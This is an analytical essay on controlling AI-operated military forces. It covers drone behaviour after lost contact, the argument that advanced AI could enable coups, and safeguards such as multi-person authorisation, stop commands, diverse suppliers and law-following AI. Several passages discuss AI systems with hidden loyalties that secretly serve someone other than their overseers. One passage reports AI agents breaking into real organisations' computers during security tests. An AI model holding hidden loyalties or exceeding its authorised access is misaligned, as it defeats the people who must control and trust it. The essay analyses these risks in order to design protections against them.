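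She also has to choose what the drones do in the meantime. A drone that stops attacking at once is safest for other aircraft but easiest to defeat by jamming. If it lands where it is, the enemy may also capture it. Flying home preserves the drone, but the enemy can follow it to its base, and it may not get there without satellite navigation.

The gap in human judgment is much smaller when a drone only finishes an attack on a target already selected. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time a civilian car may pull up beside the target, or the software may lose track of one vehicle and follow another. The sergeant might have stopped the attack in either case. But he did judge the target itself, and homing missiles have long carried similar risks. Under the American directive such a drone would be semi-autonomous, and the HALO Act's rule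 on lost contact would allow the attack.

Letting a drone search for new targets offers the most protection during a raid but is the hardest option to justify, because nobody has judged the next object it will attack. This is easier to justify against uncrewed aircraft in closed airspace than over a road. A workable order from the colonel would let each drone finish an attack on an object the sergeant had already selected. The drones could then defend the five-kilometre zone for another ten minutes before flying home, if air traffic control had cleared it of other aircraft. Enemy drones cross that zone in about two minutes, so ten minutes would cover several waves. An enemy who jammed for longer could wait to attack until the defending drones had left, so the colonel would need another defence, such as guns that soldiers on the base aim and fire themselves.

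## Could one person use an AI-run force to seize power?

Expiry times and recall signals help a commander keep her force within its orders, but they offer less protection if she wants to turn it against her own government. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, and plotters have always needed other people to carry one out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need and let a handful of people, or just one, take over even an established democracy.

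Their argument concerns AI far more capable than today's. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and run robots that can fully replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI was plausible within five or ten years.

### The argument

The case has four premises:

1. Seizing power has required many people to cooperate.
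2. Those people can refuse.
3. AI-operated forces could do the same work without refusing.
4. Controlling part of the military may be enough.

Few people dispute that coups have needed cooperation. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy going. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with one that the head of an AI company and a few trusted researchers might organise.

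According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), this dependence on human security forces restrains governments. A government cannot treat its forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders. A government with automated forces would have less reason to fear being overthrown or disobeyed.

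Davidson and colleagues base their claim that part of the military may be enough to seize power on past coups. They cite 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Their third example, in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, is weaker because French troops restored him to office within about two days. That coup took place in 1964, not 1963 as they write. All three countries also had small armies. These cases show that a few people can start a coup, but its success depends on how other armed forces respond.

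### Whom the machines would obey

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. One is that AI systems are openly loyal to the leader of an institution. A president, as commander in chief, has a respectable reason to ask that military robots put his orders first. Designers would also struggle to specify what the robots should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, an army might field the robots before anyone had settled how they should handle such a crisis.

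Another condition is hidden loyalty: a system could appear to serve the army but actually serve a company executive, an official or a foreign state. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that AI deception was still basic and easy to detect, and that nobody could easily hide a loyalty in a prominent system. They expect this to change if AI takes over most of the work of developing AI, because few people would then see how a new system was made. Detection methods may also improve, so the risk depends heavily on whether auditors' tools are as good as the developer's.

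The third is exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. People with this access could get better help with planning, propaganda or breaking into military networks, so the danger exists even if the army has no robots. Exclusive access would also make a hidden loyalty harder to find, since outsiders would have only weaker systems to search with.

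A plotter could also steal control of a force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated military could give the attacker control of it, whereas an ordinary attack only destroys it. The paper also includes sitting leaders among the possible plotters. Political scientists call it a self-coup when such a leader illegally takes powers that belong to others.

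### When soldiers refuse

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup, declaring martial law and sending troops to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that his superior had told him to go in and bring out the lawmakers, and that he instead told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. As the soldiers hesitated, 190 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

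One officer's refusal may achieve much less. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. His refusal failed because the party could replace him. His army went in under other officers, and on the night of 3 June soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. A court martial sent Xu to prison for five years.

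Soldiers' ability to refuse unlawful orders is a weaker check than it would be if each soldier decided independently. Suppose each has a 90% chance of obeying such an order. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all would obey would be 35% for a plan that needs ten soldiers and about 0.003% for one that needs 100. But soldiers watch one another. If the first few obey, the rest probably will too, though the plan may fail if the first few refuse.

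Engineers could try to build the machines to refuse unlawful orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) mentions a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for software that stops an autonomous weapon from attacking illegitimate targets. Language models can already recognise some unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals most often, at a rate of 80%. The paper calls these abilities encouraging but fragile.

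These refusals would be a poor substitute for Colonel Cho. The prompts asked for plainly illegal things, but an order to surround a parliament may come with an emergency decree and a lawyer's opinion. A drone with only an image classifier would understand neither. Yoon could have dismissed Cho but had no way to reprogram him, whereas anyone with sufficient access to a machine's software could remove its ability to refuse, perhaps from every copy at once.

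### Why officers follow one another

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers the best-known explanation of why soldiers join or resist a coup. He assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducted about 300 hours of interviews with participants in some of them. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do.

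Suppose two colonels command the only troops in a capital and a general asks both to join his coup. The coup succeeds if both join and fails if both refuse, and in either case they keep their posts. A colonel who chooses differently from the other may go to prison or die. Each therefore has reason to join if he believes the other will, even if he dislikes the general.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that officers on the ground can seldom tell how a coup is going, which makes it hard for them to guess the outcome. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, and the usual method was to seize the main radio station and announce that the army had already changed sides. Senior generals do this best because they have the connections and control the flow of information, but more junior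 officers also succeeded in a coup in Turkey in 1960.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates the theory. Its leaders had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup leaders. They cancelled the attack on the Russian parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book).

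A plotter with an obedient robot force can make the first move without persuading anybody, and officers who see the robots move may conclude that resistance is hopeless. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* presents a formal model in which dissatisfied officers may hold back after a regime survives an early test, because each expects the others to do so. Robots have no such expectations, so this source of stability would not apply to them. Applying Singh's theory to robots is an inference, since all his cases involve human troops.

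The theory also suggests that a plotter with drones would remain weak among the officers who command everything else, because they would still be guessing what the others would do, and the plotter's drones could not settle that. Orbach adds that beliefs matter more than Singh allows. In February 1936 rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, and some generals sympathised. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the generals to crush the revolt. Support vanished, and the rebels' own soldiers deserted them. Robots under the rebels' control would have stayed where they were, unless somebody loyal to the emperor could also give them orders.

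Civilians can also change the outcome of a coup, because a crowd can shame or frighten a tank crew, though not a drone. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and had a newsreader deliver their statement. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the statement lacked credibility. President Erdoğan appeared on another channel by phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Some soldiers fired on them and about 250 people died, but many other soldiers gave up.

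### Fuel, repairs and networks

Robots need people to look after them, and those people can refuse too. How soon a refusal would stop a robot depends on how often it needs servicing. A small drone that flies for 40 minutes needs somebody to change its battery and load its weapon, so a walkout by the ground crew would end its part in a coup within the hour. The armed ground robots that held Ukrainian positions in 2025 needed a reload only every 48 hours, which may be longer than a coup takes.

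Davidson and colleagues assume that robots can do manual labour as well as fight. If they can, the technicians lose their leverage, but a plotter would then need robots to refuel, repair and rearm other robots, in addition to robots to replace infantry.

A force that depends on a network is also vulnerable to losing it. Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* argues that control of information networks can never be assured in war, and a plotter would probably have no better guarantee in a coup at home. Loyal engineers could shut down the radio masts or the data centre. More autonomy makes the force less dependent on the network, but a plotter who cannot reach his robots cannot redirect them when the situation changes or call them off as part of a deal.

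### Rival forces

Even if one general controls every robot in the capital, other brigades, the air force and the police could still resist. Davidson and colleagues reply that such forces have often stayed out of coups because they feared bloodshed, were confused or believed the plotters had won. They add that someone who can interfere with other units' AI systems might keep those units from intervening.

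Robots could also make intervention more likely. In most coups both sides hesitate to fire because they belong to the same army and want to avoid a civil war. A loyal pilot who would not bomb a barracks full of fellow soldiers might be willing to bomb a warehouse full of drones. The robots would be even less likely to hold fire, so a coup of this kind could turn into a real battle more easily than those Singh studied. The side with more weapons would then have a larger advantage than his theory predicts.

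Many established democracies divide their forces among several commands and suppliers. Someone plotting to seize power would have to control enough of these forces or count on the rest not to intervene. Davidson and colleagues warn that this protection would be weaker if nearly all of a military's AI came from one developer, since a single hidden loyalty or security flaw in its systems might affect most of the force.

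### Holding a city

Today's drones can destroy a vehicle or threaten people in a street, but they are poor at searching buildings, checking identity papers, guarding prisoners or deciding whether a crowd is queuing for bread or preparing to attack. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggests 20 to 25 security personnel for every 1,000 residents. At that ratio, a hostile city of a million people would need at least 20,000 personnel, and no army has robots that could replace them.

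A plotter might not have to occupy the whole city, because most people carry on as usual if they think the coup has succeeded. But the plotter would still depend on their cooperation. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the city's water, and he gave up after four days.

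Davidson and colleagues think AI workers could eventually make such strikes ineffective. That would require AI to run the railways, waterworks and ministries, which is a much larger change than putting robots in the army. A sitting president, by contrast, already has a working administration that is used to obeying him, and he may only have to stop a parliament from meeting or a court from enforcing its ruling. A self-coup by an incumbent would therefore probably become feasible well before a seizure of power by an outsider.

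### Protection against mutiny

Refusal can also harm a lawful government. When Kapp's supporters marched on Berlin, the elected government asked the army to stop them, but most of the senior generals refused to send troops against other soldiers, and the ministers had to flee. Robots that obeyed the government would have defended it.

This benefit could be large where soldiers are the main threat to elected leaders. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, 80% of sub-Saharan African countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67% of Latin American and 50% of Asian countries. But robots that always obey the president would also protect him after he lost an election. Their obedience makes coups by officers harder but self-coups easier, so a country that seldom has mutinies gains little from it and may lose a lot. Even in such a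 country, a president could use the fear of mutiny to argue for machines that obey only him.

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that include making the machines obey the law rather than a person and requiring several people to approve major orders. Obeying the law helps when the law is clear, but in a disputed election somebody still has to decide whom the machines should treat as president.

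### What depends on future AI

Historically, plotters have needed people, and people have sometimes refused. Past cases also support the claim that part of the military may be enough, but in those cases human officers chose to stand aside. Only the claim that machines could do the work without people depends mainly on future capabilities. It requires at least three separate advances: robots that can replace infantry in a city, robots that can maintain those robots, and AI that can run enough of the state to outlast a labor strike.

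The danger could grow well before one person can run a force alone. If a plot that once took 1,500 willing soldiers takes 150, the plotter can choose more loyal people, and fewer people could reveal the plot. It is therefore more useful to ask how far AI has reduced the number of willing people a plot would need in a particular force than whether one person could run that force alone.

### Counting who can start and stop a force

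Few people having control of a force does not by itself make a disaster likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction would fail. Four counts cover both sides of that question:

- **People sufficient to start:** the fewest people who together can get the force to act.
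- **People able to stop:** those who can halt the whole action without the consent of whoever started it.
- **Share of force:** the part of the country's relevant forces under one authority.
- **Time to revoke:** how long it takes to end a commander's access once somebody decides to.

Suppose a commander unlawfully orders her unit to keep lawmakers out of a parliament for one evening. A battalion of 600 soldiers could do this with 150 of them, and a unit of 200 drones could do it with 50. All the figures in the table are illustrative and assume that the capital has 12,000 soldiers and armed police and 1,000 armed drones.

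| | 600-soldier battalion | 200-drone unit, three people per drone | 200-drone unit, one console |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sufficient to start | 150 | 150 | 11: the commander and ten technicians |
| People able to stop | 4: three superiors and a captain | 4: three superiors and a captain | 2: one superior and one engineer |
| Share of force | 5% of soldiers and armed police | 20% of armed drones | 20% of armed drones, or 100% if one login works for every unit |
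| Time to revoke | 2 hours | Up to 40 minutes, when batteries run out | 1 minute with a radio link, up to 40 minutes without |

Replacing soldiers with drones does not by itself reduce the number of people a plotter needs. At three people per drone, which is at the low end of what CSIS found for strikes with small piloted drones, the drone unit needs as many people as the battalion. The number falls when one person can direct many machines. *Automating the Kill Chain*, a blog post that puts today's ratio at one pilot per drone, predicts that a pilot will manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred. If robots also took over the technicians' work, the commander could start the action alone.

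The battalion is a weaker check than its size suggests. It has 600 soldiers, but the commander needs only 150. If she can choose whom to take, 451 soldiers must refuse before she runs short. But in practice she would send an existing company, and its captain could stop her by keeping the soldiers in their barracks.

The number of people sufficient to start resembles the size of the winning coalition in selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support a leader must have to stay in power. If the coalition is large, rewarding each member separately is too expensive, so the leader provides things that benefit everybody, such as roads and courts. If it is small, the leader can pay each member directly.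 With $100 million to hand out, a ruler can give $1,000 each to a coalition of 100,000, or $1 million each to a coalition of 100.

Soldiers are often part of a ruler's winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. If eleven technicians can do what once took 150 people, he can reward those eleven lavishly and worry less about the rest of the army. The eleven can block a parliament for an evening, but to rule for the next ten years he also needs officials, business owners or voters. The technicians might also be able to demand a high price, because he could not easily replace them that night.

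Someone who can stop the force counts only if they are independent of the commander. If the commander appointed the engineer and can lock her own superior out of the system, the correct number in the last column is zero. The superior also needs a stop command that works from a building the commander does not control.

Shares of force are hard to compare because drones and soldiers do different jobs. The battalion has 5% of the people who can guard a door, while the drone unit has no such people but has 20% of the weapons that can attack from the air. Software can also raise a share without any drones changing units. If the Autonomous Warfare Command gave one office the login for every drone in the country, that office's share of the drones would be 100%, even though its staff had no authority to order an attack.

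A superior may be able to end a commander's control of the automated unit faster than her control of the battalion. With a working link, the superior can cancel her login in a minute, whereas soldiers already in position have to hear that she has lost her post, and believe it. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may have no link and may act faster than a commander can intervene. Drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour from a base five kilometres away would reach the parliament in three minutes, so a one-minute cancellation is quick enough only if somebody notices the launch and decides what to do within two minutes. An army could measure this delay by cancelling a commander's login without warning during an exercise with unarmed drones, and timing how long the drones keep following her orders.

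## Would requiring several people to agree prevent misuse?

Shared authorisation is meant to stop a commander from activating a force alone. It requires at least k of n designated people, such as two of three officers, to agree to an action. No army appears to have published a trial of this rule on AI-operated weapons, but the United States has applied a form of it to nuclear weapons for more than sixty years.

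### Two officers and a code

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A Minuteman missile crew, for example, consists of two officers in an underground capsule. When a launch order arrives, they compare its code with one in their safe and then turn their launch switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach.

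Two disloyal officers could still agree to misuse a weapon, and coded locks address that danger. Members of Congress who toured bases in Europe in 1960 found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. President Kennedy ordered locks for such weapons in 1962. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from arming until somebody enters a code that the crew does not have.

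In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem behind such devices the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when properly ordered and never to go off otherwise, but every added lock is one more thing that can fail when the order is genuine. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force worried so much about such failures that it kept its unlocking codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. Britain lets its submarine crews fire without a code from outside, because a surprise attack might kill everyone who could send one.

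The colonel faces a smaller version of the dilemma, because her drones must always be ready for a raid but must never attack the hospital's helicopter.

### One person decides

American missile crews carry out a launch order together, but only the President can decide to give one. According to the Congressional Research Service, he doesn't need the agreement of his generals or Congress, and neither can overrule him. He identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, and the military must then transmit and carry out the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the President was fully informed, but he could not veto it.

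The crews therefore check whether an order is genuine, but not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and ended his career. A single crew also could not block a launch by refusing. Five crews share control of a squadron's 50 missiles, and Blair wrote that launch commands from any two were enough, so to block a launch, four crews would have to refuse.

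Members of the military must follow only legal orders. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal.

Speed is the main reason for this arrangement. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide. That is a good argument for letting one person order retaliation. The President may also order a first strike alone, but the argument is much weaker in that case because there may be time to ask someone else.

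Whether Congress could require a second person's consent depends partly on where the President's power comes from. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also cites several statutes. Congress can amend a statute and may be able to override a tradition, but it cannot remove a constitutional power by ordinary law.

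### Keeping AI out of the launch decision

Congress has done more to keep AI out of nuclear decisions than to share those decisions among people. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the 2025 defence act as saying that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* titles this section a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion and creates no enforceable duty.

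The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes further. The Arms Control Association reports that it would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban both. The HALO Act before the U.S. Senate would prohibit removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" presidential decisions, including decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" might cover software that warns of an incoming attack. The committee's bill is not yet law. A motion to take it up failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against.

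A president who decided on nuclear war alone, without consulting any AI, would comply with all these provisions. Other pending bills would involve more people. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A House bill, H.R. 8902, would only require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Members could then object, but the notice would not give them power to stop the launch.

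The United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need to keep nuclear decisions under human control. It is unclear whether either has acted on that statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The arithmetic of agreement

Adding a second keyholder makes it less likely that a bad request will be approved, but more likely that a good one will be held up because someone is unavailable. Suppose each keyholder has a 0.05 probability of approving a request that should be refused, and a 0.10 probability of being unavailable when a good request comes. Suppose also that their mistakes and absences are independent, so one keyholder's mistake or absence doesn't change the probability of another's.

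If both of two people must agree, the probability that both wrongly approve is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

But both are available with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a good request fails with probability 0.19.

With three keyholders, any two of whom are enough, a bad request gets through if exactly two approve or if all three do. There are three possible pairs:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

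A good request fails if at least two of the three are unavailable:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028

| Rule | Bad request gets approval | Good request fails because people are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |

The first column assumes that everyone answers, and the second that everyone who answers approves a good request. Adding the two percentages would make no sense, because bad requests may be much rarer than good ones and do a different kind of harm. If 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, requiring one person's approval blocks 99 of the 990 good ones because that person is absent, and lets a bad one through about once in 2,000 requests. Requiring two approvals out of two blocks 188 good requests and lets a bad one through about once in 40,000. Requiring two out of three blocks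 28 and lets a bad one through about once in 14,000.

Two of three therefore does better than one person on both counts. Unlike two of two, however, it doesn't let one honest officer block a launch by refusing. San Francisco's short-lived robot policy, which let any one of three senior officers approve deadly force, matches the last row. It made sure that someone would answer the phone, but an officer refused by one could in principle have called the next.

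### When the keyholders share a boss

Keyholders who serve under the same general are not independent, because he can order them all to approve. Suppose each of three keyholders still wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, 4% because the general has ordered all three to approve and 1% through their own error. Two of three then approve about 4% of bad requests, more than five times the figure in the table. Adding ten more of the general's subordinates would not bring the rate below 4%.

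If the general can replace a keyholder who refuses, he can keep replacing them until one agrees. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

Honest people can also fail together. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake, and several crews skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody missed the warheads for about 36 hours. Requiring three officers to approve a launch would likewise give little protection against a mistake if all three relied on the same faulty radar picture. At least one keyholder should therefore have a different superior and a separate source of information, such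 as a direct line to civilian air traffic control.

The 2023 directive and the HALO Act both require three senior officials to verify a new weapon jointly. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would let one official of at least under secretary rank approve it. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before the weapon's first operational use, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Three officials with different expertise should catch more honest mistakes than one. But they add less protection if the Secretary of Defense wants a bad weapon approved, because he outranks the under secretaries and the President can dismiss any of them.

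### Which decisions need a second person

A drone can enforce shared authorisation with digital signatures. For example, it can store the identities of three keyholders and accept a launch order only if two of them have signed the same text, including the targets, area and end time. But anyone who can change the list of keyholders can add two accomplices to sign the order. Replacing a keyholder or changing the rule must therefore require at least as many signatures as a launch.

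The table applies the idea to the five powers and to domestic use. These are proposals that a force would have to test in exercises.

| Decision | Who would have to agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The colonel and an officer at another headquarters | No time in a surprise raid |
| Widen targets, area or duration | The same two people | Many small extensions can add up to a large one |
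| Approve an attack | The sergeant, within limits that two people have signed | He may approve without looking |
| Use armed systems at home | The President and a federal court | A court may take hours |
| Change software or credentials | Engineers from two organisations and a military tester | An urgent repair has to wait |
| Stop | Any one of the sergeant, the colonel and her superior | False or malicious stops |

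The delay matters little for a planned launch, because the colonel can get the second signature in the afternoon and send up the drones at 22:00. To prepare for a surprise raid, the two officers could sign an emergency order in advance. It might permit attacks only on uncrewed aircraft within five kilometres, and only for 30 minutes. Under the HALO Act, one commander would carry out the independent review of new targets, without a second person's agreement.

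Domestic use needs approval from somebody outside the military, because the President commands everyone in it and can invoke the Insurrection Act alone. Davidson and colleagues suggest that judges might also have a veto over military orders. A governor would be a poor choice. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent federal troops to protect them. A governor's veto would have stopped Eisenhower, whereas a federal court had already ordered the school to admit the students. In an emergency, the President could act first, but the authorization would expire after, say, 48 hours unless a court extended it.

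For software, Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code. They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short number calculated from its weights, and storing copies in several safe places. If someone secretly retrains the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the original. The base should also keep the last approved version so that the drones can still fly if a tester rejects an update.

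### Starting and stopping

The main reason to require several people to start an attack but only one to stop it is that a wrongful pause can often be undone and a wrongful attack cannot. Stopping is also more urgent. The sergeant in the earlier example, who needed six seconds to save a helicopter, would have had no time to telephone anyone for approval.

Letting any one of three people stop the drones is also more reliable than requiring two of them to agree. If each person is independently unavailable in one emergency out of ten, all three will be unavailable in only 1 emergency in 1,000. Fewer than two will be available in 28 in 1,000, and a rule requiring two to agree would then prevent anyone from stopping the drones. American nuclear missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so every check on them has to come before launch.

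The drawback of an easy stop command is that people can easily abuse it. On the same figures, the chance that at least one of three people wrongly stops a mission is about 14%. An enemy who steals a single login can disarm the base minutes before a raid. A saboteur could trigger false stops every night until the staff learned to restart the drones without asking why. Someone plotting a coup might use the command to switch off the drones of units loyal to the government.

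The colonel can reduce the damage by limiting what each stop command does. The sergeant's command could make her drones hold fire for ten minutes without landing them or erasing their orders. Two people would have to agree to end the pause early, disable the drones permanently, or stop drones at other bases. Every stop command should carry a digital signature, so that a radio signal from outside the base has no effect and investigators can find out whose login a saboteur used. During the pause, the base would have to rely on guns that soldiers fire themselves.

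An exception is necessary when stopping is itself dangerous. If the drones are intercepting missiles over a full hospital, a pause could kill as many people as a wrong attack. The order could let one person immediately protect a particular aircraft or area but require two people to halt the whole defence.

### Several suppliers

Shared authorisation would not help if all the drones had a hidden loyalty to someone else and ignored the keyholders at the decisive moment. Davidson and colleagues therefore want militaries to develop their AI using systems from several independent companies. They also recommend that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

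Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty. If one supplier equips the whole force, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 2%. If four suppliers equip a quarter each, the chance that all four are compromised is practically zero, but the chance that at least one is rises to almost 8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what a quarter of the force could do. A quarter may be enough to surround a parliament if the rest does not intervene, so the rest must be able and willing to do so.

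Another design would have one company's system check another's. A drone might launch only if models from two suppliers both accepted the order as valid. If the risks are independent, the chance that both models are compromised is 0.04%, but a fault in either one could ground the drones. The risks may also not be independent, because two companies can build on the same freely available model, rent the same data centre or buy the same coordinating software.

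Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards while seizing power. They argue that some safeguards would be harder to remove, because a government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for AI it buys. That now looks too optimistic, since the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change its terms. They argue more convincingly that some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that even a removable safeguard can prevent one.

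### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If the keyholders all agree on something illegal, the machine might still refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose designing AI agents to reject illegal actions even when the people they serve would benefit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains that they base this on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The law of agency assumes that an employee must obey the law even when his employer tells him to break it. Otherwise an employer could profit from a crime by having someone else commit it. A soldier who shoots prisoners on orders may go to prison, but the threat of punishment can't deter a drone, so its designers would have to build in the refusal.

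The law often applies poorly to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that acts harmless for a human may do damage at the speed and scale of AI. An officer watching a public square is doing ordinary police work, but ten thousand drones watching every square could map the whole opposition, perhaps without breaking a law.

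A plotter could also divide an unlawful plan into lawful pieces. He might order one unit to park its drones near the parliament, another to close a bridge for repairs and a third to test a radio jammer. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, and suggest logging activity and reviewing it later. Prosecutors could use the logs afterwards, but somebody independent would have to read them within minutes to stop a coup that lasts one evening.

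### Who decides what is lawful?

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called properly working machines "embodiments of law". They carry out the rules their makers gave them, but in a constitutional crisis people disagree about those rules. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power through recent defence legislation. A drone's makers would have to decide whether it follows the statute and disobeys the President, or follows the administration's lawyers and ignores the limit.

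The colonel's own lawyer could decide quickly whether an order is lawful, but she may have chosen him. A judge would be more independent but much slower. Letting the model decide would give the company that trained it a large say in constitutional disputes. It would be safer to have the model refuse only plainly criminal orders, such as one to fire on lawmakers, and send doubtful ones to a lawyer outside the colonel's chain of command. The drones would hold fire on the disputed target until the lawyer decided. A court could overrule the lawyer, but the drones would have to recognise a genuine ruling, and whoever controls the channel that carries rulings to them could forge one or block a real one.

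Current models also cannot be trusted to stay within limits just because someone has stated them. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests, and OpenAI's case involved hundreds of agents. The agents had been set hacking tasks, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so these cases do not show that a drone would attack a forbidden target. But they involved some of the most capable language models, the kind of system that would have to understand an emergency decree. They are also a reason not to count copies of one model as separate keyholders, since the copies may make the same mistake or act together.

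*Superintelligence and Law* adds that society has not rejected autonomous agents, despite an old prediction that it would do so until someone had a credible way to make them safe. Governments may therefore deploy such agents before the agents' refusals are reliable. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would at least create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI.

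An unreliable model is safer as an extra check than as a substitute for a person. Suppose two of three officers must approve an order, and a model that can only refuse then examines it. If the model catches 80% of the bad orders the officers approve, the share of bad orders that go ahead falls from 0.725% to 0.145%. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of the good orders they approve, the share of good orders that are blocked rises from 2.8% to about 7.7%. Both figures assume that the officers stay as careful as before. If they start to approve doubtful orders because they expect the model to catch the bad ones, much of the gain disappears.

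## Would rotating commanders and limiting their terms reduce the danger?

Term limits address the power the colonel might build up over ten years in command, while shared authorisation limits what she can do with her drones on one night.

Governments have long worried about commanders who stay in one post for years. Such a commander decides promotions and dangerous assignments, and she fills junior posts with people she trusts. After a few years, many of her soldiers owe their careers to her and may follow her even against the government. Moving her elsewhere separates her from those soldiers, and her successor has to build loyalty from scratch.

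### Rome's short emergency office

In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator, who outranked every other magistrate. One of the two consuls, the republic's ordinary heads, usually named him. By custom he had to resign as soon as he had finished his task. Ancient writers also mention a limit of six months, though the recorded cases do not always fit it. For about three centuries, no dictator appears to have used the office to stay in power.

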